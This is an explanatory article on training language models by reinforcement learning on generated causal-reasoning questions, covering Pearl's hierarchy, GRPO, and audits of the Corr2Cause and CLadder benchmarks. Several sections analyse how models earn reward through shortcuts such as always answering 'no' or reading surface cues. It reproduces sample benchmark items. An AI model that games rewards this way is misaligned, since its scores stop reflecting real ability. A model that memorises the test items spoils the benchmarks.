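# Training language models by reinforcement learning on causal reasoning tasks: what the tasks measure and what models learn

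## How a causal question becomes a training task

Reinforcement learning on causal reasoning tasks trains large language models on questions about cause and effect whose answers a program can calculate. The program generates a small causal model, so all the causes and probabilities are known. It writes a question about the causal model, calculates the answer and compares the language model's response with it. Training then makes matching responses more likely.

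Causal questions about an invented world are attractive training tasks because researchers can calculate the right answers. In medicine or economics, by contrast, people usually disagree about the true effect of a treatment or policy, and nobody can observe whether a patient who took a drug would have lived without it. Researchers can also produce thousands of questions about invented worlds, make them harder by adding variables, and test a trained model on causal structures absent from its training. However, the model is rewarded for right answers, which it can often reach with little causal reasoning. Much of the research tries to distinguish those answers from ones reached by reasoning about causes. Some of this research involves no reinforcement learning. For example, CLadder, the best-known generator of causal questions, is a benchmark for testing models.

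### Causal graphs and structural causal models

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* entry, the mathematics of causal modeling began in the 1920s with the American biologist and statistician Sewall Wright. Judea Pearl contributed most to the version that computer scientists now use.

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows from direct causes to their effects, in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable. A structural causal model also specifies how each variable gets its value. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) uses Pearl's definition, in which the model consists of background variables U, which represent everything the model leaves unexplained; variables V inside the model; a function for each V that computes its value from its direct causes and the background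 variables that affect it; and a probability distribution over U. All the randomness comes from the background variables, so once their values are fixed, the functions determine every other value. The graph records only which variables enter each function, so many different structural models share one graph.

An example with three variables is enough for most of what follows. Z is whether a person exercises, X is whether they take a certain supplement, and Y is whether they are in good health a year later. Exercise affects both of the other variables, and the supplement affects health. Half the population exercises. Of those who do, 80% take the supplement, and of those who don't, 20%. The chance of good health depends on both:

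| Exercises (Z) | Takes the supplement (X) | P(Y=1), chance of good health |
|---|---|---|
| No (0) | No (0) | 0.3 |
| No (0) | Yes (1) | 0.2 |
| Yes (1) | No (0) | 0.8 |
| Yes (1) | Yes (1) | 0.7 |

In each group, the supplement lowers the chance of being healthy by ten percentage points. Someone who compared people who take it with people who don't, without separating the groups, would conclude that it improves health.

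### Seeing and setting

Pearl sorted questions about such a system into three levels. Association questions are about which things tend to occur together, such as how healthy the people who take the supplement are. Intervention questions are about what would happen if someone set a variable from outside, for instance by giving everybody the supplement. Counterfactual questions are about how a case already observed would have gone if something had been different.

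The first calculation is for association, which compares people who take the supplement with people who don't. Exercisers and non-exercisers are equally common, so half the population takes the supplement, and 80% of the takers exercise. Their chance of good health is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60. Only 20% of non-takers exercise, and their chance of good health is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40. Takers are therefore 20 percentage points more likely to be in good health than non-takers.

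Pearl writes interventions with the do-operator. P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is the chance of good health when X is forced to 1. To compute it, one replaces the function that normally decides X with the constant 1 and leaves the rest of the model alone. Exercise then has no influence on who takes the supplement, so half of those who take it exercise, the same share as in the population. The result is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45. Setting X to 0 gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55, so the supplement lowers the chance of good health by ten percentage points. A randomised trial makes the same change in the real world by using a coin toss to decide who gets the treatment.

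Exercise is a confounder here, a common cause of the supposed cause and its effect, which makes the two vary together over and above anything one does to the other. In the graph the trouble travels along the path X ← Z → Y. The path leaves X against the direction of an arrow, hence the term "backdoor path". Backdoor adjustment removes its contribution by averaging over Z:

P(Y=1 | do(X=x)) = Σz P(Y=1 | X=x, Z=z) × P(Z=z)

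The formula for the association is almost the same, but its last term is P(Z=z | X=x). The causal calculation weights by the share of exercisers in the whole population, while the associational one uses their share among people with that value of X. In a larger graph, the variables averaged over must block every backdoor path, and none of them may be an effect of X. Choosing those variables is the step that requires causal understanding, since the sum itself takes only basic arithmetic.

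Every term on the right-hand side of the adjustment formula can be estimated from observational data, but the formula gives the causal effect only because the graph justifies using it. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) prove in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that, for almost all structural causal models, information from one level of the hierarchy does not determine the answers to questions at higher levels. A training question that gave correlations but no graph and asked for the size of a causal effect would therefore often have no right answer to reward.

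They also use a fictional drug to show how much the answers can differ between levels. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to the disease. Resistance tends to cause hypertension, and doctors tend to prescribe the drug to patients with hypertension. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others. Treated patients survive 74% of the time and untreated ones 32%, yet survival would be 25% if everyone got the drug and 40% if nobody did. The counterfactual level adds information that neither comparison provides. The drug would have saved about 2% of the untreated patients who died and killed about 90% of the untreated patients who survived. So the doctors were choosing well, even though treating everyone would lead to more deaths than treating no one.

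### Looking back at a single case

Answering a counterfactual question takes three steps, which Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, calls abduction, action and prediction. Abduction infers the hidden state of the case from what was observed. Action, or intervention, sets the variable in question to a new value, as the do-operator does. Prediction computes the outcome from the changed model, keeping the hidden state inferred in the first step.

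The first step separates these questions from questions about intervention. Pearl's shortest illustration is a bet on a fair coin. Either guess wins half the time, so an experiment would find that the guess has no effect on the chance of winning. But a player who has just won knows that the other guess would have lost, because the win reveals how the coin fell and the counterfactual changes the guess while keeping that result fixed.

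At this level, a program that grades answers needs more than probability tables. Suppose someone took the supplement and is in poor health, and the question is whether they would have been healthy without it. Abduction gives a 60% chance that they exercise, since among unhealthy supplement takers, exercisers outnumber non-exercisers by three to two. The rest depends on how luck enters the function for Y. One possibility is that each person draws a single random number, uniform between 0 and 1, and is healthy whenever it is no higher than the probability in the table. An exerciser who took the supplement and fell ill must then have drawn a number above 0.7, and one in three such draws falls under the 0.8 that would have applied without the supplement. For a non-exerciser, the figure is one in eight. The probability that this person would have been healthy without the supplement is then 0.6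 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 1/8 = 0.25.

Alternatively, each row of the table might have its own independent draw. Then bad luck with the supplement carries no information about luck without it, so the answer is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60.

Both versions reproduce the table exactly and agree on every association and intervention. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2026) uses a single draw per variable in the models behind its CauGym tasks. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate draw for each combination of causes in its dataset, RLCausal. A program that grades counterfactual answers has to assume one version, so a question is fair only if its text specifies which one or if both give the same answer.

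### The parts of an environment

In reinforcement learning for language models, an environment is a source of tasks, a way for the model to respond, and a rule that scores the response. For causal questions, the source is a generator. Lu and colleagues' generator draws a random graph, fills in the probabilities for each variable, picks a question at one of the three levels, and solves it by exact calculation, so nobody has to label anything.

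The prompt describes the task in words. For the supplement example, it would list the arrows, give the probabilities and ask for the chance of good health if everyone took the supplement. The model writes a reasoning trace, which is the text before its final answer, and then gives the answer in a fixed format. A program called the verifier extracts that answer, compares it with the stored answer, 0.45, and returns a number called the reward. In RLCausal, 80% of the reward depends on whether the answer matches the correct probabilities within a small tolerance, and 20% depends on whether it is in the right format. A wrong answer in the right format therefore still receives some reward, which helps early in training, when a model may not yet follow the format.

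Causal questions suit this arrangement because their answers are short. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, call data unverifiable when "a reasonably simple automatic procedure" cannot check the answer, and their standard example is a long mathematical proof. A probability is easy to check this way. An explanation of why exercise confounds the comparison would be much harder to check, as a proof is, and most environments do not try to score it. In those environments, a response that reaches 0.45 through two mistakes that cancel out gets the same reward as one that adjusts for Z correctly.

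The form of the answer affects how strongly a match indicates correct reasoning, because some answers are easier to guess. The correct answer to "Does the supplement improve health?" is no, which a random guess would match half the time. A guess is far less likely to match a numerical answer such as 0.45. CauGym requires both a yes or no and a probability to four decimal places.

### From reward to training

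Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce supplied text by raising the probability of each successive word. The target text varies between studies. In their main comparison, Lu and colleagues use only the answer, without reasoning. Chen and colleagues use step-by-step solutions that a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, has rewritten as natural prose. "SFT" in a results table can therefore refer to either kind of training, and a finding that reinforcement learning beats it is less informative when the training text contained no reasoning.

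Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not require worked solutions. The language model writes its own attempts, the verifier checks them, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a fully documented training recipe that applied RLVR as its last stage, after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and training on preferences between responses. Some supervised training usually comes before RLVR. Chen and colleagues start with a small amount, then use reinforcement learning, for which their generator only has to supply questions and final answers.

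Most of the work on causal tasks uses an RLVR algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Its source is *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where the aim was to save memory. Older methods train a second network, about as large as the language model, to estimate how well an average response to a given question would do. GRPO replaces the estimate with a sample. It draws a group of responses to the same question, scores them all, and gives response i the advantage

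A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage raises the probability of every word in the response, and a negative one lowers it. In the original paper, a learned reward model produced the scores. When a verifier produces them instead, they are typically 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the supplement question and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each right response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. If four attempts were right, the advantages would be +1 and −1. If none were right, every reward would equal the mean and the formula would give zero divided by zero. Implementations set the advantage to zero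 in this case, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes, so the model learns nothing from that question. The same happens when all eight are right.

These silent groups are common. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that with right-or-wrong rewards, the size of the update from a question is proportional to the standard deviation of its group's rewards. The update is therefore largest when half the attempts are correct, and zero when all are correct or all are wrong. If the model solves a question with probability p, a group of G attempts is silent with probability p^G + (1−p)^G. For a question the model gets right 5% of the time, about two-thirds of groups of eight are silent. Across 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight are silent.

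*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a strong correlation (r = −0.86) between the share of problems that a model never solves during training and its relative performance. This does not establish that unsolved problems cause worse performance, because a model that is better for any reason would leave fewer problems unsolved. The GRPO formula gives a stronger reason to expect that effect. GRPO strengthens what a model already sometimes does, so it has nothing to strengthen when a causal task is far beyond the starting model. Environment designers can generate easier questions, with fewer variables or simpler graphs, until some of the attempts succeed.

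Yes-or-no questions almost always produce a training signal, because even blind guessing gives a group of eight answers a mix of right and wrong more than 99% of the time. But Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that a lucky guess gets exactly the same advantage as a correct answer reached by reasoning in the same group. By their accounting, a model that reasons its way to the answer 20% of the time and otherwise guesses at random is right 60% of the time, and only a third of its right answers come from reasoning.

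Over many groups, the effects of lucky and unlucky guesses tend to offset each other, so training should still favor reasoning that succeeds clearly more often than chance. The risk is greatest early in training, when attempts at real reasoning fail more often than guesses do. Wang and colleagues tested a modified algorithm on mathematics problems with a 0.5-billion-parameter model. On AQuA, a multiple-choice benchmark, ordinary GRPO lowered the model's score from 31.9% to 29.5%, while their version raised it to 35.4%. But DAPO, a GRPO variant that keeps the standard-deviation scaling and discards groups in which every answer gets the same reward, reached 36.2% on AQuA and came within half a point of their version on average. So although the algebra behind the problem is sound, it is less clear how much the problem harms training in practice.

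### What a causal task may test

"Causal reasoning" covers several skills, and a task usually needs only some of them. One is knowing causal facts, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. A model can learn these from text, and some critics hold that models do little else. Task generators are designed to keep such knowledge from helping, either by using invented words for variables or by putting familiar words in unfamiliar relations. In CauGym's example question, for instance, traffic congestion has a direct effect on rainfall.

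Causal discovery is the skill of inferring the graph from correlations, data or experiments. In the supplement example, all three variables are correlated with one another, and no amount of observational data on them could establish whether exercise leads people to take the supplement or the supplement leads people to exercise.

Once the graph is known, the model still has to select a valid formula, which depends on whether the question is about association, intervention or a counterfactual, and on whether to adjust and for which variables. It then has to calculate the answer, and with ten variables the calculation can be long and easy to get wrong.

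The skills a score reflects depend on the prompt. CauGym's standard questions give the arrows in the causal graph, the probabilities and the type of effect, so the model only has to find the formula and do the arithmetic. Lu and colleagues chose RLCausal's format to focus on derivation and calculation. They say CLadder also requires the model to read a story, recognise the type of question and translate it into symbols.

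The three levels of causal question normally differ in how much one must know to answer them. RLCausal gives the language model the complete causal model, so the questions differ only in how much work they take. The RLCausal paper points out that this usually makes association questions harder than intervention questions. In the supplement example, the association question needed an extra step, working backwards from the supplement to the share of exercisers, while the intervention question used the 50% given at the start. A high score on RLCausal's intervention questions is therefore evidence of competent probability calculation under a stated rule. Scoring higher on them than on association questions does not show a higher level of causal understanding.

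### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the generated tasks without using the causal structure that determines those answers. Researchers can expose a shortcut by changing the causal structure, keeping the task's surface features the same, and checking whether the model's answer changes as it should.

Reversing one arrow in the supplement example changes the supplement's effect from −0.10 to +0.20. In the new version, people who take the supplement feel energetic and start to exercise, so X causes Z, and both still affect Y. The question keeps the same names, observed frequencies and nearly all of its wording, and only the statement about the arrow's direction changes. Exercise is now one of the ways the supplement affects health, so there is no confounder to adjust for. The chance of good health is therefore 0.60 when X is set to 1 and 0.40 when X is set to 0, the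 same as when X is only observed.

A model that always averages over the third variable answers −0.10 to both questions, which is right for the original and wrong for the reversed one. A model that always subtracts the two observed rates gets only the reversed question right. If the generator produced only graphs that suit one of these rules, a model following that rule would always receive full reward. Neither rule involves guessing, and a model can apply either one with a fluent reasoning trace and correct arithmetic.

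Real generators produce questions of this kind. In the sample question that Chen and colleagues print, nothing confounds the effect of traffic congestion on appearance, so the correct adjustment set is empty and subtracting one stated probability from the other gives the right answer, 0.3847. They were aware of the problem, and one of their test sets contains only questions that require backdoor adjustment. A model that merely subtracts would fail on that set, but a model that had learned to adjust every time would not. Detecting the second model takes a test that uses the same wording for graphs that require adjustment and graphs that don't.

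## Corr2Cause: inferring causes from stated correlations

The questions about the supplement came with a causal graph. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a benchmark in which the model has to infer the graph itself. Each question has a premise, which lists which variables are correlated and which are independent, and a causal hypothesis. The model has to judge whether the hypothesis follows from the premise.

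In one of the shortest questions, the premise is that A, B and C are the only variables, A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A is independent of B. The model must decide whether A directly causes C, and the right answer is yes. Knowledge of the world doesn't help because the variables are only letters, and there is no noisy data to analyse because the correlations are given as facts.

There are six kinds of hypothesis about a pair of variables. Four are that one variable causes the other, directly or indirectly, in either direction. The other two are that the variables have a common cause or a common effect.

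### Graphs that correlations cannot tell apart

Two variables are independent if knowing one doesn't help you predict the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if this holds among cases with the same value of the third. If the supplement did nothing, people who took it would still be healthier on average, because more of them exercise. But takers and non-takers would be equally healthy among exercisers, and also among non-exercisers. Supplement use and health would then be correlated, but conditionally independent given exercise.

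Different graphs can produce the same list of correlations and independencies. For example, A and C are correlated but independent given B in all three of the graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C. As with exercise and the supplement, more data would not show which graph is right. Such graphs are Markov equivalent, and together they form an equivalence class. Two graphs belong to the same class if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same v-structures, which are places where two variables with no arrow between them both point to a third.

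In Corr2Cause, the answer is yes only if the hypothesis is true in every graph of the class. The answer is no whether the hypothesis is false in all of the graphs or only some. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) reprints an example with four variables. All pairs correlate, but D is independent of B given A, and of C given A. The hypothesis is that A and B have a common effect. This would be true if A caused the other three variables and B caused C. Reversing the arrow between B and C keeps every statement in the premise true but leaves A and B with no common effect, so the answer is no.

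### The PC algorithm

Jin and colleagues found the right answers by listing the graphs in each class. The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, can work them out from the premise alone:

1. Draw a line between every pair of variables.
2. Remove the line between any two variables that are independent, either outright or given some set of other variables. Record that set.
3. Find every trio in which X and Y both connect to Z but not to each other. If Z is not in the set recorded for X and Y, point both lines at Z.
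4. Direct any remaining line if the opposite direction would create a cycle or a new v-structure. The rules for this step are known as Meek's rules.

The result is a partly directed graph, or CPDAG. An edge is an arrow if it points the same way in every graph in the class, and an undirected line otherwise.

In the three-variable question, the algorithm starts with lines joining A to B, A to C and B to C. A and B are independent with nothing held fixed, so it removes the line between them and records an empty set. C is not in that set, so both remaining lines must point at C, which gives A → C ← B. Any other directions would have made A and B correlated. Only one graph is left, so A directly causes C.

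A and B also become dependent once C is known. Suppose A and B are fair coins and a bell, C, rings if at least one lands heads. Knowing how one coin landed doesn't help you predict the other. Once the bell has rung, the chance that B landed heads is two-thirds, but if you then learn that A landed tails, you can be certain that B landed heads. This pattern, in which independent causes become dependent given their effect, makes it possible to infer the direction of an arrow from correlations. It is rare in small graphs. Only three of the benchmark's 90 three-variable questions have the answer "yes", and all three are about this graph.

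The algorithm relies on two assumptions, and Corr2Cause builds in both. The first is that no hidden variable causes two of the listed ones, since such a variable could explain why A and C correlate. The second, called faithfulness, is that variables are never independent by coincidence, as they would be if two effects cancelled exactly.

### The 2023 results

Jin and colleagues generated every structurally distinct graph with two to six variables, 6,325 in total, and sorted them into 2,376 equivalence classes. From these they produced 207,972 questions, about 95% of which involve six variables.

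They first tested 17 models not trained on the task. Their main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's yes answers that are right, and recall is the share of valid hypotheses to which it answers yes. BART MNLI, a small model already trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, had the best F1, at 33.38 out of 100. GPT-4 scored 29.08.

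These scores overstate the models' ability. Curie, a version of GPT-3, accepted every hypothesis and scored 26.43, less than three points below GPT-4. GPT-4 accepted every valid hypothesis about a common cause, but only because it accepted most hypotheses of that kind. It accepted none of the valid hypotheses about direct causes.

Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned 17 models on about 206,000 questions with their answers, using supervised training, not reinforcement learning. RoBERTa-Large MNLI, a small model previously trained on sentence pairs, scored 94.74.

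### Renamed variables and paraphrased hypotheses

To find out what the fine-tuned models had learned, Jin and colleagues changed the test questions in two ways that didn't affect the right answers, without retraining the models. In one test they paraphrased the hypothesis, for instance by replacing "directly causes" with "directly affects". In the other they renamed the variables by reversing the alphabet, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X.

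| Fine-tuned model | Original F1 | Paraphrased | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 79.85 | 61.73 | 41.57 |
| GPT-2 | 89.18 | 56.76 | 31.70 |
| LLaMA-7B | 91.98 | 56.41 | 53.92 |
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 94.74 | 55.45 | 67.87 |

The PC algorithm works equally well whether a variable is named A or Z, so whatever these models learned depended heavily on particular letters and phrases. The data contained such cues. For example, Jin and colleagues found that hypotheses containing "a cause for" were disproportionately invalid.

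The letters may have held a stronger cue. The generator drew arrows only from earlier variables to later ones. If it also assigned letters in that order, a later letter never caused an earlier one, and a model could reject any hypothesis to the contrary without reading the premise. With the alphabet reversed, a model using that rule would reject every true causal claim. The errors of RoBERTa-Large MNLI fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. On one kind of indirect-cause hypothesis, 91% of its yes answers were still right after renaming, but its recall fell from 94% to 30%.

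The models may still have learned something about causal structure. RoBERTa-Large MNLI kept an F1 of 67.87 after the variables were renamed, far above the 26.43 for always answering yes. Some of the drop may also come from unfamiliar variable names. The dataset has a vocabulary of only 65 tokens, so fine-tuning never showed the models Z as a variable name. A model could have learned a sound method for variables named A to F and fail to apply it to new names.

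Neither change addresses the overlap between the original test set and the training data. Each six-variable equivalence class produces 90 questions, and Jin and colleagues split those questions at random, so almost every six-variable premise in the test set must also appear in training with other hypotheses. A model could therefore do well by memorising facts about each premise. Testing on classes absent from training would rule this out, as would altering one independence statement so that the right answer changed.

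### Reasoning models and staged prompts

Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) later raised the F1 of Google's PaLM 2 from 30 to 64 by telling it how to solve the problem. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, they broke the PC algorithm into eight questions with worked examples and passed each answer on to the next prompt. Renaming the variables in the worked examples so that they no longer matched those in the test questions did not lower the score, and paraphrasing the examples lowered it only slightly.

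Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, gave the task to models that write long reasoning traces. Their baseline was a single prompt that named the PC algorithm and listed its steps. Their staged version used four prompts, one each for the undirected graph, the v-structures, the remaining arrow directions and the verdict on the hypothesis, in that order. Between stages, a program turned the model's output into structured input for the next prompt. They trained no models and tested on all 1,162 questions in the benchmark's revised test set.

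| Model | F1, single prompt | F1, four stages |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 70-billion-parameter distilled version | 48.56 | 65.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1, full version | 64.57 | 79.83 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 66.28 | 83.83 |

The improvement required more computation. Token use per question rose from about 4,000 to 11,000 for OpenAI's o3-mini, and from 8,000 to more than 25,000 for the full DeepSeek-R1. Both models were almost perfect at the first two stages. The F1 of o3-mini then fell to 95 for the remaining directions and 84 for the verdict, which requires checking whether a claim holds in every graph of the class.

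Even the single prompt specified which algorithm to use, so these scores mainly measure how reliably a model can carry it out. That is still a real ability, which the models of 2023 mostly lacked. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar did not repeat the renaming and paraphrase tests, but their models were not fine-tuned on Corr2Cause, so there is less reason to suspect that they relied on its wording.

Scores from 2026 depend just as much on the set-up. In *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on worked solutions to 18 other types of causal question and kept Corr2Cause as an unseen test. F1 rose from 32.3 to 47.7 for Qwen3-4B and from 33.0 to 42.5 for Qwen3-8B. Two 32-billion-parameter models without this training scored 34.5 and 33.3. The gains cannot come from memorising Corr2Cause's premises or phrases, because the training data contained none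 of its questions. The small models still scored far below o3-mini with staged prompts.

Roy and Parbhoo report the highest recent score, 93.2, for the model GLM-5.1, which got 34.2 when asked directly. In their system, the model proposes candidate graphs and then answers simple questions about what would change if someone set a given variable. A separate program uses the answers to update the probability of each graph and makes the final choice, so much of the reasoning happens outside the language model. The paper gives two different accuracies for this run, 97.1% and 94.1%, so its figures need some caution. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026) reports that, as of September 2026, prompting methods still fell short of the algorithm itself, especially on questions with more variables.

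### When "no" is usually right

No published study appears to have trained a model on Corr2Cause with RLVR. The evidence on this task comes from prompting and SFT, and SFT and RLVR have been compared directly only on other tasks, such as calculating with a fully described causal model. Corr2Cause seems suited to RLVR because a program generates the questions and each has a one-word answer to check, but rewarding accuracy alone would probably train a model to answer "no" by default.

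Only 18.57% of the hypotheses in the dataset are valid. In the test set used for the 2023 scores, 15.23% are valid, so a model that always answers no is right 84.77% of the time. Its F1 is zero because it never accepts a valid hypothesis. GPT-4's accuracy on the same questions was 64.60%, so with a right-or-wrong reward, it would have received a higher reward by always answering no.

GRPO would push a weak model toward always answering no. Suppose a model guesses without using the premise. Whenever its attempts at a question include both answers, the update favors the right one, and on average these updates are equally strong for valid and invalid hypotheses. But invalid hypotheses are 4.4 times as common, so the model drifts toward no. Once it always says no, all its attempts at a question get the same reward, so the advantages are zero and it learns nothing more. A model that can already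 reason well enough to recognise some valid hypotheses can avoid this, because its yes answers to those questions get positive advantages. But it must be right more than 81% of the time to get a higher average reward than it would by always answering no.

Giving a larger reward for a correct "yes" does not help in standard GRPO. Each question has only one right answer, so the larger reward multiplies every reward in the group by the same number, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it out. F1 cannot simply replace accuracy as the reward for a single response, because it is calculated over a whole set of answers. It is easier to change the mix of questions so that half the hypotheses are valid.

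The balance also has to hold within each kind of hypothesis. In the 2023 test set, about a third of the hypotheses about common effects were valid, compared with about one in thirteen of those worded "is a cause for, but not a direct one". A model could learn those rates and ignore the premise. The number of variables is another cue, since the share of valid hypotheses rises from zero with two variables to 18.85% with six.

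Accuracy can reward guessing, and it can also fail to show improvement. In *Structured Thinking Matters*, Sun, Nogueira and Silva (2025) had Qwen3-32B write out a graph of the stated correlations before answering. Its recall on valid hypotheses rose from 33.89% to 65.56%, and its F1 rose from 32.71 to 48.26. Its accuracy fell from 78.40% to 78.23%, so a reward based on accuracy would have slightly favored answering without the graph.

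The imbalance is total in Roy and Parbhoo's extended version of the benchmark, which has 18,000 questions on graphs with 7 to 24 variables. The correct answer to every question is no. They report that a fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large averaged 52.2% and their own system 86.0%. They conclude that fine-tuning cannot handle large graphs, but a program that always answered "no" would have scored 100%.

A different remedy is to ask the model for the whole partly directed graph. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar scored their intermediate stages against the correct graphs, and a verifier could do the same during training. With six variables, the model would have to get 15 pairs right, so giving the same answer every time would rarely match the correct graph.

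## CLadder: high scores without the information needed to reason

CLadder supplies the causal graph that Corr2Cause makes the model infer. Each CLadder question describes a small causal model in everyday language, gives some facts or probabilities, and has a yes-or-no answer. Zhijing Jin, Yuen Chen and colleagues released the benchmark in 2023 with the program that generates it. GPT-4 answered 62% of the questions correctly, where guessing would get about half right. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 now gets almost 95%.

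In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, an audit of the benchmark, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) argue that these high scores more likely come from models learning patterns that the generator leaves in its questions than from progress in causal reasoning. This matters for training as well as evaluation, because any pattern that predicts the answers also predicts the reward. The training experiments on CLadder described below used SFT, not RLVR.

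### From a causal graph to a yes-or-no question

The generator combines a causal graph, a story that fits it, a set of probabilities and one of ten question types. A solver calculates the answer, and a template turns everything into English. Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *RE-IMAGINE*, print an example, which reads as follows in slightly simpler wording:

> Imagine a world in which only these conditions hold. The husband directly affects the wife and the alarm clock. The wife directly affects the alarm clock. The alarm rings with probability 8% if neither of them sets it, 54% if only the wife does, 41% if only the husband does, and 86% if both do. The wife sets the alarm 74% of the time when the husband doesn't and 24% of the time when he does. Ignoring the effect that goes through the wife, does the husband make the alarm more likely to ring?

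This question is about the natural direct effect, meaning the difference the husband would make if the wife behaved as she does when he leaves the alarm alone. The solver takes the difference he makes in each of her two cases and weights it by how common that case is:

0.26 × (0.41 − 0.08) + 0.74 × (0.86 − 0.54) ≈ 0.32

The result is positive, so the answer is yes. With the same numbers, a question about the indirect effect has a different answer. The wife is much less likely to set the alarm when her husband does, so his effect through her is about −0.23.

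The question is easier than the full calculation because a yes-or-no answer doesn't require the size of the effect. The husband raises the chance that the alarm rings whether or not the wife sets it, so a model can answer yes without using the 74% or the 24%.

The ten question types cover all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy:

| Level | Question type | What the model must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Marginal probability | Whether an outcome is more likely than not overall |
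| Association | Correlation | Whether the outcome is more common when another variable is present |
| Association | Explaining away | Whether learning about one cause changes the chance of another, once their shared effect is known |
| Intervention | Average treatment effect | Whether setting the cause would make the outcome more likely |
| Intervention | Backdoor adjustment | Whether to compare overall rates or go group by group |
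| Intervention | Collider bias | Whether a correlation within a selected group means that one variable affects the other |
| Counterfactual | Effect of treatment on the treated | Whether treated people would have done better or worse without treatment |
| Counterfactual | Natural direct effect | Whether the cause matters apart from its effect through a third variable |
| Counterfactual | Natural indirect effect | Whether the cause matters through that third variable |
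| Counterfactual | Deterministic counterfactual | Whether an outcome would have happened, under rules that involve no chance |

The standard version has 10,112 questions. Some stories agree with common sense. In others, the generator replaces one variable with something unrelated, so that a full moon might affect vaccination rates, or all the variables with invented words such as "zory" and "gwet".

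In 2023, GPT-4's score rose from 62.0% to 70.4% with CausalCoT, a prompt containing instructions to extract the graph, identify the question type, write the formula and then calculate. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2026) ran the full benchmark on two open models that write reasoning traces. Qwen3-32B scored 84.2%, and a 32-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.0%. Both scored lowest on counterfactuals, at 71.5% and 67.9%.

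### Predicting answers without a causal graph

Clarke and colleagues ran the original generator to produce 9,866 new questions, so that models could not have memorised the answers. They found that two numbers are nearly enough to answer the questions about average treatment effects. Many of these questions give the chance of the outcome without the treatment, then the chance with it, and ask either whether the treatment would increase the outcome or whether it would decrease it. A model can answer by comparing the two numbers and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". The same rule works for most questions about the effect on the treated.

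To measure how well such cues predict the answers, they trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs included the length of the question, the number of probabilities, the first, second and last probabilities, and which of these were larger. They also included whether words and phrases such as "increase", "not" and "overall" appeared, but not which variables cause which. The forest answered 86.8% of questions held out from its training correctly. A second forest, which received the probabilities and a numerical summary of the text from the older language model BERT, reached 76.2%.

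The generator's code partly explains this. In the easy version of the benchmark, each effect in the 37 stories told in ordinary words has the same direction every time the story appears, so recognising the story is often enough to answer the question. In some graphs, two variables are connected only through a shared effect, so neither can affect the other, whatever the probabilities.

The collider-bias questions have the simplest cue. In one example, talent and effort both help students get into an elite institution, and among those admitted the two have a correlation of −0.66. Asked whether talent affects effort, the right answer is no, because selecting on a shared effect creates the correlation, as learning that the bell had rung did for the two coins. But the code doesn't use the graph or the correlation. It returns "no" if the question is whether one variable affects the other and "yes"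 if the question is whether it does *not*. The forest got all of these questions right.

Comparing the first two probabilities is the correct method when they are the outcome's rates with and without the treatment and there is no confounder. It fails on the supplement example, which has a confounder.

Some of the audit's average-effect questions list as many as seven probabilities, the number needed to describe the supplement example in full. The first two should not be enough to answer such a question. If they still predict the answer, the generator must be producing probabilities that make the rule work. Separate scores for graphs with and without confounders would show how much of the forest's success comes from how the probabilities are generated and how much from using the correct method.

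### Do language models use the same patterns?

A forest's success shows that a shortcut exists. Whether language models take it is a separate matter, and the audit's scores for individual question types give a mixed answer. These are the accuracies for the forest and for three OpenAI models that reason before answering:

| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
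| Average treatment effect | 96.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Effect on the treated | 99.0% | 88.6% | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 58.6% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 88.9% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| All ten types | 86.8% | 91.7% | 94.7% | 93.5% |

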